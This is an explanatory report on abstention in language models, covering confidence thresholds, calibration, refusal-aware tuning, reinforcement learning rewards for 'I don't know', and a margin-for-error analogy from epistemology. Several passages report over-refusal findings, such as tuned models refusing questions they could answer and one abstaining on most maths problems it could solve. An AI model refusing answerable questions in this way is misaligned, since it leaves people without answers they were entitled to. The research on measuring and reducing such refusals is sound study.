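# Where learned abstention fails in language models

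## Answering, abstaining and the confidence threshold

Selective prediction is the study of machine learning systems that may abstain, or decline to answer. Such a system's performance depends on how often it answers and how often those answers are wrong. Engineers first studied the problem in the 1950s, for machines that recognised printed characters. Interest in it has returned with large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they can produce false answers as fluently as true ones. A language model abstains when it replies "I don't know" or something similar.

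*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention in language models by Wen, Yao and colleagues, groups refusals by their reasons. A model may refuse because the question has no answer or is too vague to have one, because the answer would violate safety, privacy or other human values, or because the model does not know enough. From here on, this report covers only the third kind, which is the only one that depends on how likely the model's answer is to be right.

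### Ten questions

Suppose a model answers ten factual questions, and each answer has a confidence score, which is any number used to estimate whether the answer is correct. The table lists invented results from the highest score to the lowest.

| Question | Confidence score | Answer | Coverage down to this row | Selective risk down to this row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
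| B | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| C | 0.92 | wrong | 30% | 33% |
| D | 0.88 | right | 40% | 25% |
| E | 0.81 | right | 50% | 20% |
| F | 0.74 | right | 60% | 17% |
| G | 0.63 | wrong | 70% | 29% |
| H | 0.55 | right | 80% | 25% |
| I | 0.40 | wrong | 90% | 33% |
| J | 0.25 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

If the model has to answer all ten questions, it gets four wrong, so its base risk, the error rate without any abstention, is 40%. With a threshold of 0.70, the score below which it abstains, the model answers A to F and abstains on the other four. Its coverage, the share of questions it answers, is 6/10 or 60%. Its selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong, is 1/6 or about 17%, since C is the only mistake among the six. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) uses these definitions for image classifiers, and researchers on language models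 have adopted them.

Lowering the threshold one row at a time gives a coverage and a selective risk at each step. Plotting selective risk against coverage produces the risk-coverage curve. The curve does not have to rise steadily. Here it jumps to 33% at question C, falls to 17% by F and ends at the base risk. An operator who can tolerate a selective risk of 20% should stop at F, while one who can tolerate 25% can go on to H.

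The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. With ten questions, the area is the mean of the last column, 0.22. A score that ranked all six right answers above the wrong ones would give 0.11, and a score with no information about correctness would average 0.40. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area as the expected selective risk when coverage is picked at random.

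*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that the area counts confident mistakes too heavily. Question C, for example, counts towards the selective risk in every row from the third down, and in the third row it is one of only three answers. It contributes 0.14 of the total of 0.22, about fourteen times as much as J. The paper proposes dividing the released errors by the number of all questions, answered or not, before taking the area, which reduces C's contribution to eight times J's. The reason this matters is that the usual area gives confident errors more weight regardless of the data, so it is biased as evidence on whether confident or borderline errors do the damage.

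Scores that ignore coverage, the share of questions a model answers, are misleading. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a hypothetical cautious model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right with a bolder one that answers 80% and gets 90% right. Over all questions, the cautious model gives fewer false answers (0.05% against 8%) and the bolder model gives more correct ones (72% against 4.95%). These rates don't measure which model is better at choosing what to answer, because the bolder one might also reach 99% if it gave only the 5% of answers it was most confident in. Even withholding answers at random lowers the rate of false answers. The paper therefore compares systems at the same coverage.

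Error rates at the same coverage can differ widely between confidence scores. Geifman and El-Yaniv tried two scores with the same image classifier on ImageNet, a big collection of labelled photographs. At 60% coverage, 10% of the released answers were wrong with one score and more than 20% with the other.

### When answering pays

How high the threshold should be depends on what a mistake costs compared with an abstention. C. K. Chow worked out the optimal rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), and a simple scoring scheme is enough to derive it. Give a correct answer 1 − τ points, a wrong answer −τ points and an abstention zero, where τ (tau) is a number between 0 and 1. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, score language models in this way: at τ = 0.85 a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85.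 Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right. Answering then earns on average

p(1 − τ) + (1 − p)(−τ) = p − pτ − τ + pτ = p − τ.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering is better when p is greater than τ, abstaining is better when p is smaller, and the two are equally good when p = τ.

At τ = 0.70, the ten-question system with its threshold at 0.70 earns 5 × 0.3 − 0.7 = 0.8 points. If it had answered all ten questions, it would have scored −1.

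The same rule follows from other scoring schemes. In the model that Franc and colleagues attribute to Chow, errors and abstentions each carry a loss, and the system should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from abstaining. This is the rule above if an error has a loss of 1 and an abstention a loss of 1 − τ. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose that test-setters state the scoring in the question itself, with one point for a correct answer, zero for "I don't know", and a penalty of τ/(1 − τ) for a mistake. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 (the paper mistakenly gives 2) and 9 points at 0.9. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), He, He and colleagues point out that multiplying these scores by 1 − τ gives back the scheme of 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for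 a mistake and 0 for abstaining, without changing when the system should answer.

The cost of abstaining is often hard to quantify, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. An operator may find it easier to set a tolerable selective risk and maximize coverage, or to fix the coverage and minimize selective risk. Franc and colleagues prove that both problems have the same kind of solution as Chow's: answer when the chance of error is below a threshold, abstain when it is above, and, if necessary, choose at random with a set probability when it is exactly at the threshold.

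The confidence threshold and the tolerated risk are different numbers. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of half its questions and an 85% chance on each of the others. An operator who tolerates a selective risk of 10% can let it answer everything, because its average error rate is 10%. A threshold of τ = 0.90 applied to each question would make the model abstain on the second half and lower the risk to 5%. He et al. state that, in general, a system that follows the rule perfectly is right on at least a share τ of the answers it gives. Its accuracy is usually higher than τ.

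Chow's rule only requires knowing which side of the threshold p is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a threshold of 0.8. Once p is certain to exceed 0.8, it doesn't matter whether it also exceeds 0.88 or 0.96, because the system answers either way. But an estimate of p can fall on the wrong side of the threshold. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities fed into it contain errors.

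### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence scores can fail in two separate ways, through poor calibration or poor discrimination. Calibration is how closely the scores match the frequency of correct answers. If the scores are well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The ten questions make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer has the higher score in 19 of them, so the AUROC is 0.79.

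A model that is right on 60% of questions and assigns every answer a confidence score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated. But its scores have no discrimination, so no threshold can separate correct answers from wrong ones. The model would withhold every answer at a threshold of 0.70 and release every answer at 0.50.

A model that assigns 0.99 confidence to every right answer and 0.95 to every wrong one ranks its answers perfectly but is badly calibrated, because its answers at 0.95 are never right. With a threshold of 0.70, it gives every wrong answer, and raising the threshold to 0.97 withholds all of them.

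Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) divided the raw scores of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by 4.1, a constant fitted on 1,000 separate questions. This brought the average gap between confidence and accuracy under five percentage points. The AUROC stayed at 0.90, because the division preserves the order of the answers. For the same reason, this kind of rescaling can't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

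Discrimination also affects the risk-coverage curve. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation* (2019) proves that, when two models are equally accurate, one has the better risk-coverage curve throughout if and only if it has the better ROC curve. This equivalence does not hold when their accuracies differ. As Traub and colleagues note, AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, does not account for how often a model is right, so a model can release fewer errors at the same coverage just by being more accurate.

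### Three kinds of abstention error

With the threshold at 0.70, the ten-question system makes two mistakes that anyone with an answer key can count. It answers C incorrectly (a released error) and abstains on H, which it would have answered correctly (a withheld correct answer).

A wrong-side decision is harder to see. It means answering when p, the true chance of being right, is below the threshold τ, or abstaining when p is above it. Wrong-side decisions and visible mistakes can each occur without the other. For example, an ideal abstainer that knows p exactly never makes a wrong-side decision. With τ = 0.70, it answers a question on which p is 0.90, as it should, but it will still be wrong one time in ten.

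*Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) gives a formula for the errors that remain under the ideal rule. As a share of all questions, they equal the integral of (1 − p) f(p) from p = τ to p = 1, where f is the density of questions over p. If 1,000 questions are spread evenly from p = 0 to p = 1 and τ = 0.70, the ideal abstainer answers 300 and gets 45 wrong, a selective risk of 15%. It abstains on the other 700, 245 of which it would have answered correctly, so 290 of its decisions look like mistakes even though all of them followed the ideal rule.

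The derivation of Chow's rule also shows that a wrong-side decision loses |p − τ| points on average. With τ = 0.70, answering at p = 0.65 loses 0.05 points and answering at p = 0.10 loses 0.60. A system can therefore make many wrong-side decisions near the threshold and lose few points.

A model can answer about the right share of questions and still often misjudge which ones to answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose, before attempting a mathematics problem, between solving it and handing it to a stronger system. The model chose to solve 82.4% of the problems and, by their test, was able to solve 81.8%, but only 79.0% of its individual choices were right. These figures imply that it took on about 11% of the problems without being able to solve them and handed over about 10% that it could have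 solved. The two kinds of error nearly cancelled out in the overall rate.

That test raises the awkward question of what the "true chance" of a right answer is. Yang and colleagues had the model try each problem five times and counted it as able to solve the problem if at least one attempt succeeded. Kumaran and colleagues ran GPT-4o twenty times on each question, shuffling the answer options, and used the share of correct runs to measure difficulty. Another approach is to group questions by the model's confidence and see how often it is right in each group.

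Repeated trials and pooling can give very different chances that an answer is correct. If a model gives the same false date of birth on all twenty tries, with a confidence of 0.95 each time, its chance by repeated trials was zero, and answering was far on the wrong side of the threshold. By pooling, the chance was 95% if the score is well calibrated, and the answer is one of the five errors per hundred that even an ideal abstainer would release at that confidence. Some of the disagreement about where abstention fails may come only from differences over which chance to count.

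### Where the score comes from

Five confidence scores recur in work on language models.

- Answer probability is the probability that the model assigns to the words of its own answer as it produces them.
- P(True) comes from showing the model a proposed answer, asking whether it is true, and comparing the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" as the next word.
- Stated confidence is the model's own report, as a number or in words; Kumaran and colleagues used a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
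- Semantic entropy requires several answers to the same question: software groups those that mean the same, and the more widely they scatter over different meanings, the lower the confidence.
- A probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to the model's internal activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a question, to estimate whether the answer will be correct.

Across the four models that Kumaran and colleagues compared, answer probability and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, so one can't stand in for the other. Stated confidence was worse than answer probability at predicting correctness, but adding it to answer probability helped predict when the models abstained. Semantic entropy relies on agreement between answers, and Terven and colleagues note that such methods can miss a mistake the model repeats consistently.

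### Three thresholds

The word "threshold" covers three things in this literature, and a finding about one need not hold for another.

Even without a numerical rule, a model has an implicit threshold, the confidence at which it abstains half the time. Kumaran and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,000 four-option factual questions and recorded its calibrated confidence in each answer. They then asked the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The model abstained on 56.6% of them, and the researchers used a fitted curve to estimate its implicit threshold at about 77%. The prompt advised that it was "better to be safe than sorry", so a different wording might well have produced a different figure.

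GPT-4o shifted gradually from abstaining to answering as its confidence rose. Its policy temperature, which measures how gradual this shift is, was 20 percentage points. At that temperature, a model whose confidence is 20 points above its threshold still abstains about 27% of the time. An ideal abstainer with a threshold of 77% would get at least 77% of its answers right. GPT-4o got 69.1% right when it could abstain, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question.

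A user can also state a threshold in the prompt, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* recommends, but models may follow it only loosely. When Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only above a given confidence, it was far more cautious than instructed. With a stated threshold of about 46%, it abstained half the time when its confidence was 80%. By the same fit, with a stated threshold of 70%, it would abstain half the time at about 93% confidence. Google's Gemma 3 27B was too willing to answer under the same wording, abstaining on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%. It abstained reliably only when the prompt was rephrased. One response to such loose compliance is abstention training, which makes the model itself decide when to abstain.

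An engineer can instead leave the model's answers unchanged and fit a threshold, outside the model, to a confidence score. Terven and colleagues use 500 labelled examples to turn P(True) into a calibrated probability, and release an answer only if that probability exceeds τ. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a score that only has to rank the answers, and choose the cut-off from labelled examples to reach a desired error rate with a statistical guarantee. Because their score need not be a probability, a cut-off of 0.93 doesn't necessarily mean a 93% chance that an answer is correct.

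A misplaced threshold is easy to move once someone notices it, but moving it would do little for question C in the table. To exclude that error, the system would have to abstain on every question scored 0.92 or lower, leaving only two of the ten answered. Question G, scored 0.63, is different because the system would answer it with a threshold of 0.60 but not with one of 0.65. Researchers disagree about whether the typical problem for language models that abstain is questions whose chance of a correct answer is close to the threshold or questions on which the model is confidently mistaken. This determines how many questions a system must leave unanswered to guarantee an error rate when nobody knows exactly where its threshold lies.

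## The case that a model can be taught when to abstain

Supporters of abstention training trace confident guessing to the way developers usually train models. After a model learns from a huge body of text, developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with correct answers. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) point out in *R-Tuning* that many of those questions concern facts the model never learned from the text. Fine-tuning on them pushes the model to answer anyway, and no example shows it admitting ignorance. Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out replies and a grader scores them, has the same effect if only correct answers earn points, because a guess might earn a point and "I don't know" never does.

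On this view, a model guesses because nobody trained it to abstain, and better examples or better scoring should fix that. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that accurate confidence scores are not enough, because even a perfectly calibrated model will give false answers to questions beyond its knowledge if it always answers.

### Tuning on the model's own mistakes

R-Tuning is the origin of refusal-aware tuning, which builds the training examples from the model's own results:

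1. The model answers each training question once.
2. The researchers compare its answers with the answer key.
3. Where the model was wrong, they replace the correct answer in the training set with an expression of ignorance, such as "It is impossible to know". Where it was right, they keep the answer.
4. They fine-tune the model on the result, so that it learns to answer questions like those it got right and to decline questions like those it got wrong.

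Later researchers usually use the name "R-Tuning" for procedures that replace answers, though Zhang and colleagues treated replacement as a variant. Their main version keeps the correct answer in every example and then asks whether the model is sure. The model learns to reply "I am sure" where it had been right and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. This version also gives a confidence score, which combines the probability of the answer with the probability of "sure". In both versions, labels based on a single attempt are noisy for questions that the model gets right only some of the time.

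The tests used three models with 3 to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which is small by current standards. One dataset, ParaRel, contains questions about simple facts, such as a person's citizenship. The researchers trained the models on some of its subject areas and held back others for testing. On the held-back areas, the largest model, tuned by the four steps above, answered 30% of the questions and got 76% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, the same model answered every question and got 42% right.

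Those two accuracies come from different coverage, so comparing them proves little. But Zhang and colleagues also tested the original model on the questions that the tuned model chose to answer. It got 69% of them right, compared with 34% of all the held-back questions. This implies that it got only about 20% right on the questions the tuned model refused. The tuned model, even in subjects absent from its training examples, picked out questions that the original could mostly answer.

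A second experiment compared learned uncertainty with uncertainty measured afresh for each question. One model, after ordinary fine-tuning, answered every test question ten times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence score. For the other model, the researchers sampled ten answers per question only during training, and used them to label the most uncertain half of the training questions "unsure". The model with learned uncertainty had the higher average precision, a measure that rises when right answers rank above wrong ones, in all twelve comparisons. For the largest model size on the held-back ParaRel questions, learned uncertainty scored 80.9 and measured uncertainty 69.1. Some of the gain came from more right answers, which also raise average precision. Still, the learned score did better without needing ten answers to every test question.

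Zhang and colleagues go further and call refusal a "meta-skill", an ability that a model learns from several tasks and applies to others. They tuned models on a mixture of five datasets and tested them on a sixth, where average precision was again higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. They also tested unanswerable questions, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. The largest model refused 96% to 98% of these in three collections, while the original model refused 5% to 28%, although its prompt allowed refusal. A model that refused everything would score 100% on those collections, so the result on the sixth dataset is better evidence for the claim.

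Learned abstention transferred badly in a harder test. Wei and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on factual questions with a modified version of the four-step procedure. The model tried each training question 256 times, and they changed the answer to "I don't know" only if every attempt failed. They then tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The model had solved 83.0% of them before tuning, but abstained on 91.3% afterwards. It had learned to abstain without learning to judge when it should do so in mathematics. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier findings that abstention learned this way generalizes poorly between subjects, and that later fine-tuning can erode it.

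### Rewarding "I don't know"

Reinforcement learning replaces the fixed examples with a score for each reply. In TruthRL, the model writes a group of replies to each question and another language model grades them. A correct answer scores +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The training algorithm compares each reply's score with the average for its group and makes the above-average replies more likely. Wei and colleagues also trained a model with a score of −1 for everything except a correct answer. Abstaining then scored no better than answering wrongly, and the model almost stopped doing it.

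These rewards imply a threshold. Suppose that abstaining earns r and that the model's answer has a chance p of being right. Answering then earns on average

p(1) + (1 − p)(−1) = 2p − 1.

Answering is better when 2p − 1 > r, that is, when p > (1 + r)/2. The threshold is 0.50 when r = 0, as in TruthRL. It is 0.25 when r = −0.5 and 0.75 when r = +0.5. An operator who wanted a threshold of 0.90 would need r = 0.8.

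Comparing replies within each group leads to the same threshold. If r = 0 and a group of eight replies contains two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, the average reward is −2/8 = −0.25, so abstention is above average and training makes it more likely. With four right answers and two wrong ones, the average is +0.25 and training makes abstention less likely. Abstention becomes more likely when the share of right answers among the replies that attempt one is below (1 + r)/2. The relevant probability is therefore how often the model is right over repeated trials. If all eight replies give the same wrong answer, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the question.

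Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with each of the three values of r. The table gives the results on CRAG, a set of factual questions for which the model also receives web pages that may help. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Abstained | Right | Wrong | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 15.4% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 32% |
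| 0 | 0.50 | 24.0% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 26% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 33.7% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 24% |

A higher reward for abstaining led to more abstention, as the formula predicts, but the thresholds look only roughly right. If the three models differed in nothing else, the extra questions skipped in the second row would have a 25% to 50% chance of a right answer, but the figures imply 13%. For the extra questions skipped in the third row, the chance should be 50% to 75%, and the figures imply 63%. When both are scored with r = −0.5, the model trained with that reward earns 23.1 points per hundred questions and the model trained with r = 0 earns 25.2, so training with a reward evidently does not guarantee the behaviour that would maximize it.

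The main results use r = 0. On CRAG, training cut wrong answers from 43.5% of all questions to 19.4% and raised correct answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. Across CRAG and three datasets not used in training, wrong answers fell from an average of 54.1% to 18.8%.

The best evidence that the model abstains on suitable questions comes from tests on the same four datasets without supporting documents. The version trained only for accuracy answered every question and got 36.7% right. TruthRL abstained on 48.5% of the questions and got 31.0% right, which is 5.7 points fewer right answers but 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. If the accuracy-trained model had abstained at random on as many questions, its share of right answers would have fallen by about 18 points. A comparison at matched coverage would be needed to tell whether TruthRL judges its own answers better than an outside threshold could.

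TruthRL also avoided the failure in mathematics. On GSM8K it abstained on 2.7% of problems and solved 84.6%, possibly because it grades new replies as the model changes, while refusal-aware tuning fixes its labels beforehand. Wei and colleagues tried adding fixed labels, with a reward of +1 for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 attempts before training. On CRAG the margin of right over wrong answers fell from 37.2 points to 32.7. They suggest that the labels went out of date during training.

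The gains were smaller for a stronger model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, whose wrong answers on the four datasets fell from 28.6% to 21.0%. Several similar methods have followed, and *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) notes that they all need tasks with an objective check, such as a verifiable answer or a premise known to be missing.

### Leaving the threshold open

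With TruthRL, an operator who wants a different threshold has to retrain the model. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by adding one marker to the start of every refusal in the training examples and a different marker to the start of every ordinary answer. The trained model begins each reply by choosing between the markers, and it refuses whenever the probability it gives the refusal marker exceeds a cut-off that the operator can adjust.

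The researchers tested this with Llama 3 8B on 1,379 requests, 1,000 of which the model should refuse. Just training with the markers raised the F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken refusals into one number, from 0.918 to 0.940. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 then raised mistaken refusals from 13.3% to 22.8% of the requests that deserved an answer. Many of the requests were unsafe, incomplete or beyond what a text-only program can do, so the experiment shows that the cut-off controls how often the model refuses, but is weaker evidence that a model can detect when its own factual answer is likely to be wrong. The probability was also poorly calibrated, with an average gap of 0.27 between the predicted and actual refusal rates.

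Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, directly train how a model ranks its answers by confidence. The model gives every answer with a stated confidence, and the operator chooses the threshold afterwards. The reward comes from the area under the risk-coverage curve. Training pools 1,536 replies and sorts them from most to least confident. The k-th of N replies has a weight of 1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/N, which it earns if it is right and loses if it is wrong. These weights match how much each error adds to the area, so in the ten-question example an error on C would again count about fourteen times as much as an error on J. The reward rises most when the model moves its wrong answers down the ranking.

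On questions similar to the training set, the area fell to 0.44 when Luo and colleagues applied their method to Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba. It was 0.56 after training for accuracy alone and 0.51 after training for accuracy and calibration together. When each version answered 10% of the questions, 66.0% of the answers were right with their method, 45.5% with accuracy training and 53.5% with the combined training. To rule out differences in knowledge, they then looked only at questions that all three versions got right or all three got wrong. On these, stated confidence averaged 0.37 higher for right answers than for wrong ones with their method, compared with 0.02 for accuracy training and 0.06 for the combined training. Their method produced much worse calibration than the combined training did, so the model's stated confidence is useful for ranking answers but unreliable as a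 probability.

Results were weaker on medical exam questions. The researchers wanted 75% accuracy from a model that got fewer than 60% right when it answered everything. It reached 78.9% on the test questions but answered only 3.0% of them, or about 38 of 1,273. The confidence threshold was already at its maximum of 1.0, so raising it could not have removed the roughly eight remaining mistakes.

### Too many refusals

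Critics first objected that abstention training makes models refuse questions they could answer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, measured this with Qwen2.5-7B. They used repeated answers to identify which questions the model knew, then counted how many of those it refused. The model refused none of them before R-Tuning and 10.5% after. With ten irrelevant documents in the prompt, it refused 35.5% before tuning and 67.8% after.

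Supporters reply that the fault lies in the choice of examples and rewards. Zhou and colleagues themselves put irrelevant documents into the training examples and kept the correct answer as the target wherever the model knew it. This brought the 67.8% down to 27.0%, below the untuned model's rate. But when one of the ten documents did contain the answer, the model refused 17.1% of the questions it knew, while the untuned model refused none.

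Jain and colleagues found that training a model to refuse questions about recent events also made it refuse about 15% of ordinary trivia questions, up from almost none. Adding an equal number of similar but answerable questions about events to the training data prevented the increase.

Rewards can also help teach a model when to abstain. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter model on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Before training, the model abstained on 9.4% of the unanswerable questions and 18.8% of the answerable ones. Training without a penalty for mistaken abstention raised these rates to 82.4% and 36.2%. A penalty of 1 point brought the rate on answerable questions down to 20.4%, close to that of the untrained model, but also lowered the rate on unanswerable questions to 68.1%.

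### Dependence on the prompt

The other early objection was that a trained model may abstain only when its prompt tells it to. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal and nothing for a mistake, so a model scores better by abstaining when its chance of being correct is below a threshold of 0.10. This worked well in their main experiments, where one 4-billion-parameter model recognized 5.5% of unanswerable mathematics problems before training and 78.1% after.

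They then trained a model with an instruction to say "I don't know" when a question had no answer, but included the instruction in only half of the prompts. In the test they left it out of every prompt, and the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that the model already produces. If the model never refuses without the instruction, the grader has no refusals to reward.

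Wang and colleagues recommend putting the instruction to abstain in the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation. This is practical for developers who control the prompt, but a model that needs the instruction has not learned to abstain unprompted. TruthRL's test prompts also include an instruction to answer "I don't know" when uncertain, so its results don't show how much the model would abstain without one.

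Prompts can also cause abstention where none is needed. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models choose an extra option in true-or-false questions just as often when it is labeled with a random word, such as "Cerulean", as when it is labeled "Unknown". The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches models to follow requests. A high abstention rate in such a test may therefore partly reflect a learned preference for the extra option.

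## The case that abstention errors lie near the threshold

Better examples and rewards can only help if a model can tell which side of its threshold a question falls on. Some researchers think abstention goes wrong because a model misjudges questions whose chance of a correct answer is close to the threshold, even though it correctly judges those it is almost sure to get right or almost sure to get wrong. This view has some support from a principle in the philosophy of knowledge and from experiments on the examples that teach models to say "I don't know".

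### The margin for error

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that knowledge needs a margin for error. A person knows that a condition holds only if it also holds in the cases they could not tell apart from their own. Someone who looks over a stadium of 20,000 people can know by looking that it holds more than 10,000, but not that it holds more than 19,999, because a crowd of 19,999 would look the same. The margin for error is how far a case must be from a boundary for someone to know which side it is on.

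Williamson's best-known use of the principle concerns a person who wakes up freezing, warms up very slowly and feels hot by noon. All morning they attend to whether they feel cold, and they notice no change from one millisecond to the next. Suppose that whenever they feel cold, they know it. As Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, sets it out, the argument derives a contradiction from this:

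1. At dawn the person feels cold, so they know that they feel cold.
2. By the margin for error, if they know at one millisecond that they feel cold, they still feel cold at the next.
3. So they feel cold at the next millisecond, and therefore know that too.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 until noon gives the result that they feel cold at noon, when in fact they feel hot.

Williamson keeps the margin for error and gives up the supposition. In the last millisecond of feeling cold, the person does feel cold but can't know it. The same reasoning works for almost any boundary a person crosses gradually, so a person can be above a boundary without being able to know it.

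Step 2 rests on the idea that a true belief isn't knowledge if the person could easily have held it falsely. Srinivasan also assumes that people who believe something in one situation have some disposition to believe it in a very similar one. A person who believes "I feel cold" in the last cold millisecond would therefore be somewhat disposed to believe it a millisecond later, when it is false.

Berker (2008) presses a standard objection in *Luminosity Regained*: feelings and beliefs about them may be too closely connected for this argument to work. If a person who pays attention believes that they feel cold exactly when they do feel cold, the belief stops at the same instant as the feeling, and there is no nearby false belief to prevent the true one from counting as knowledge.

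Srinivasan replies that confidence can be misplaced even when belief is not. Suppose someone watching a full glass drain counts as believing it is at least half empty once their confidence reaches 80%. If that happens exactly at the halfway point, the belief is never false. But just before halfway, they were 79% confident of something untrue and might well have acted on it. Srinivasan argues that this is too close to a mistake for the belief a moment later to count as knowledge. The argument would not apply to a mind whose confidence jumped from 0% to 80% exactly at halfway, though physical systems rarely behave like that. Berker finds the standard too strict because a belief can count as unreliable under it even when the belief has never been false and could not easily have been.

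### From knowledge to abstention

This applies to language models that abstain by analogy. The boundary is the threshold τ, and the condition is that p, the chance of a right answer, is above τ. If the threshold is 70%, a model should answer a question it has a 71% chance of getting right and abstain on one where its chance is 69%. But if nothing in its internal state distinguishes the two questions, it has no basis for answering only the first.

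In *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Agolli (2026) draws on a related area of epistemology to ask whether an AI agent should drop a conclusion whenever its self-assessment rejects it. The paper distinguishes the information a system contains from the information its self-assessment can use. This distinction also matters for the analogy, because a model's stated confidence might be imprecise near the threshold while a probe of its activations gives a more precise estimate. A margin for error would then belong to a particular confidence score, not to the model as a whole.

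A bigger gap in the analogy is that failing to know something is different from getting it wrong. Merlo, in *Privileged access without luminosity*, accepts Williamson's conclusion for the sake of argument and maintains that people's beliefs about their own minds could still be right nearly always, or even always. Similarly, a model could choose the correct side of its threshold on every borderline question without knowing that it had. Williamson's principle alone therefore does not predict any abstention errors.

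The argument for the margin may not even apply here. Mahtani (2008), in *Williamson on inexact knowledge*, objects that it fails when the quantity in question is the same in all the similar cases. A finished model's chance of answering a particular question correctly is arguably such a quantity, because it changes only if someone changes the model or the prompt.

The analogy predicts errors only if the estimate varies around the truth, as a scale's reading does. Weatherson's *Margins and Errors* discusses a scale with a margin of 10 grams and an object with a mass of 830 grams. Even if the scale reads exactly 830, the user can know only that the mass is between 820 and 840. Suppose postage goes up at 825 grams. The object is over the limit, but the user can't know that, and a second weighing might read 824 and lead to the wrong stamp.

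### The noisy-reading model

Suppose that a language model estimates its chance of success on each question. The estimate equals the true chance, p, plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model answers when the estimate exceeds the threshold τ and abstains otherwise.

If p is below τ, a wrong-side decision happens when the random error is larger than τ − p. If p is above τ, it happens when the error pulls the reading down by at least p − τ. Because the bell curve is symmetrical, one formula covers both:

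probability of a wrong-side decision = Φ(−|p − τ|/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table uses τ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1. Its last column gives the errors that would appear against an answer key if the model knew p exactly and followed the ideal rule. In these rows the ideal rule is to abstain, so those errors are all withheld correct answers.

| True chance p | Distance from threshold, in units of σ | Wrong-side decisions with noise | Visible errors under the ideal rule |
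|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.1 | 46% | 49% |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 31% | 45% |
| 0.40 | 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.30 | 2 | 2% | 30% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | 0.0003% | 5% |

Wrong-side decisions are common close to the threshold and very rare more than two standard deviations from it. Their total number also depends on how many questions lie close to the threshold.

Data could easily contradict these figures. With unbiased noise, the model can't be on the wrong side of the threshold more than half the time at any value of p. It should answer a question on which it has a 5% chance of being right only about three times in a million. If a model regularly answers such questions, its readings contain some error other than this kind of noise. Even a modest bias can push the share of wrong decisions above half. If the readings ran 0.1 too high on average, the model would answer 69% of the questions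 at p = 0.45, when it should abstain on all of them.

The last column shows why counting visible errors isn't enough to test this view. With a threshold of 0.5, visible errors peak at the threshold even for a model with no noise, because a question with a 50% chance of a correct answer goes wrong half the time whether the model answers or abstains. To show that the model misjudged questions near the threshold, a researcher also needs a separate estimate of p for each question.

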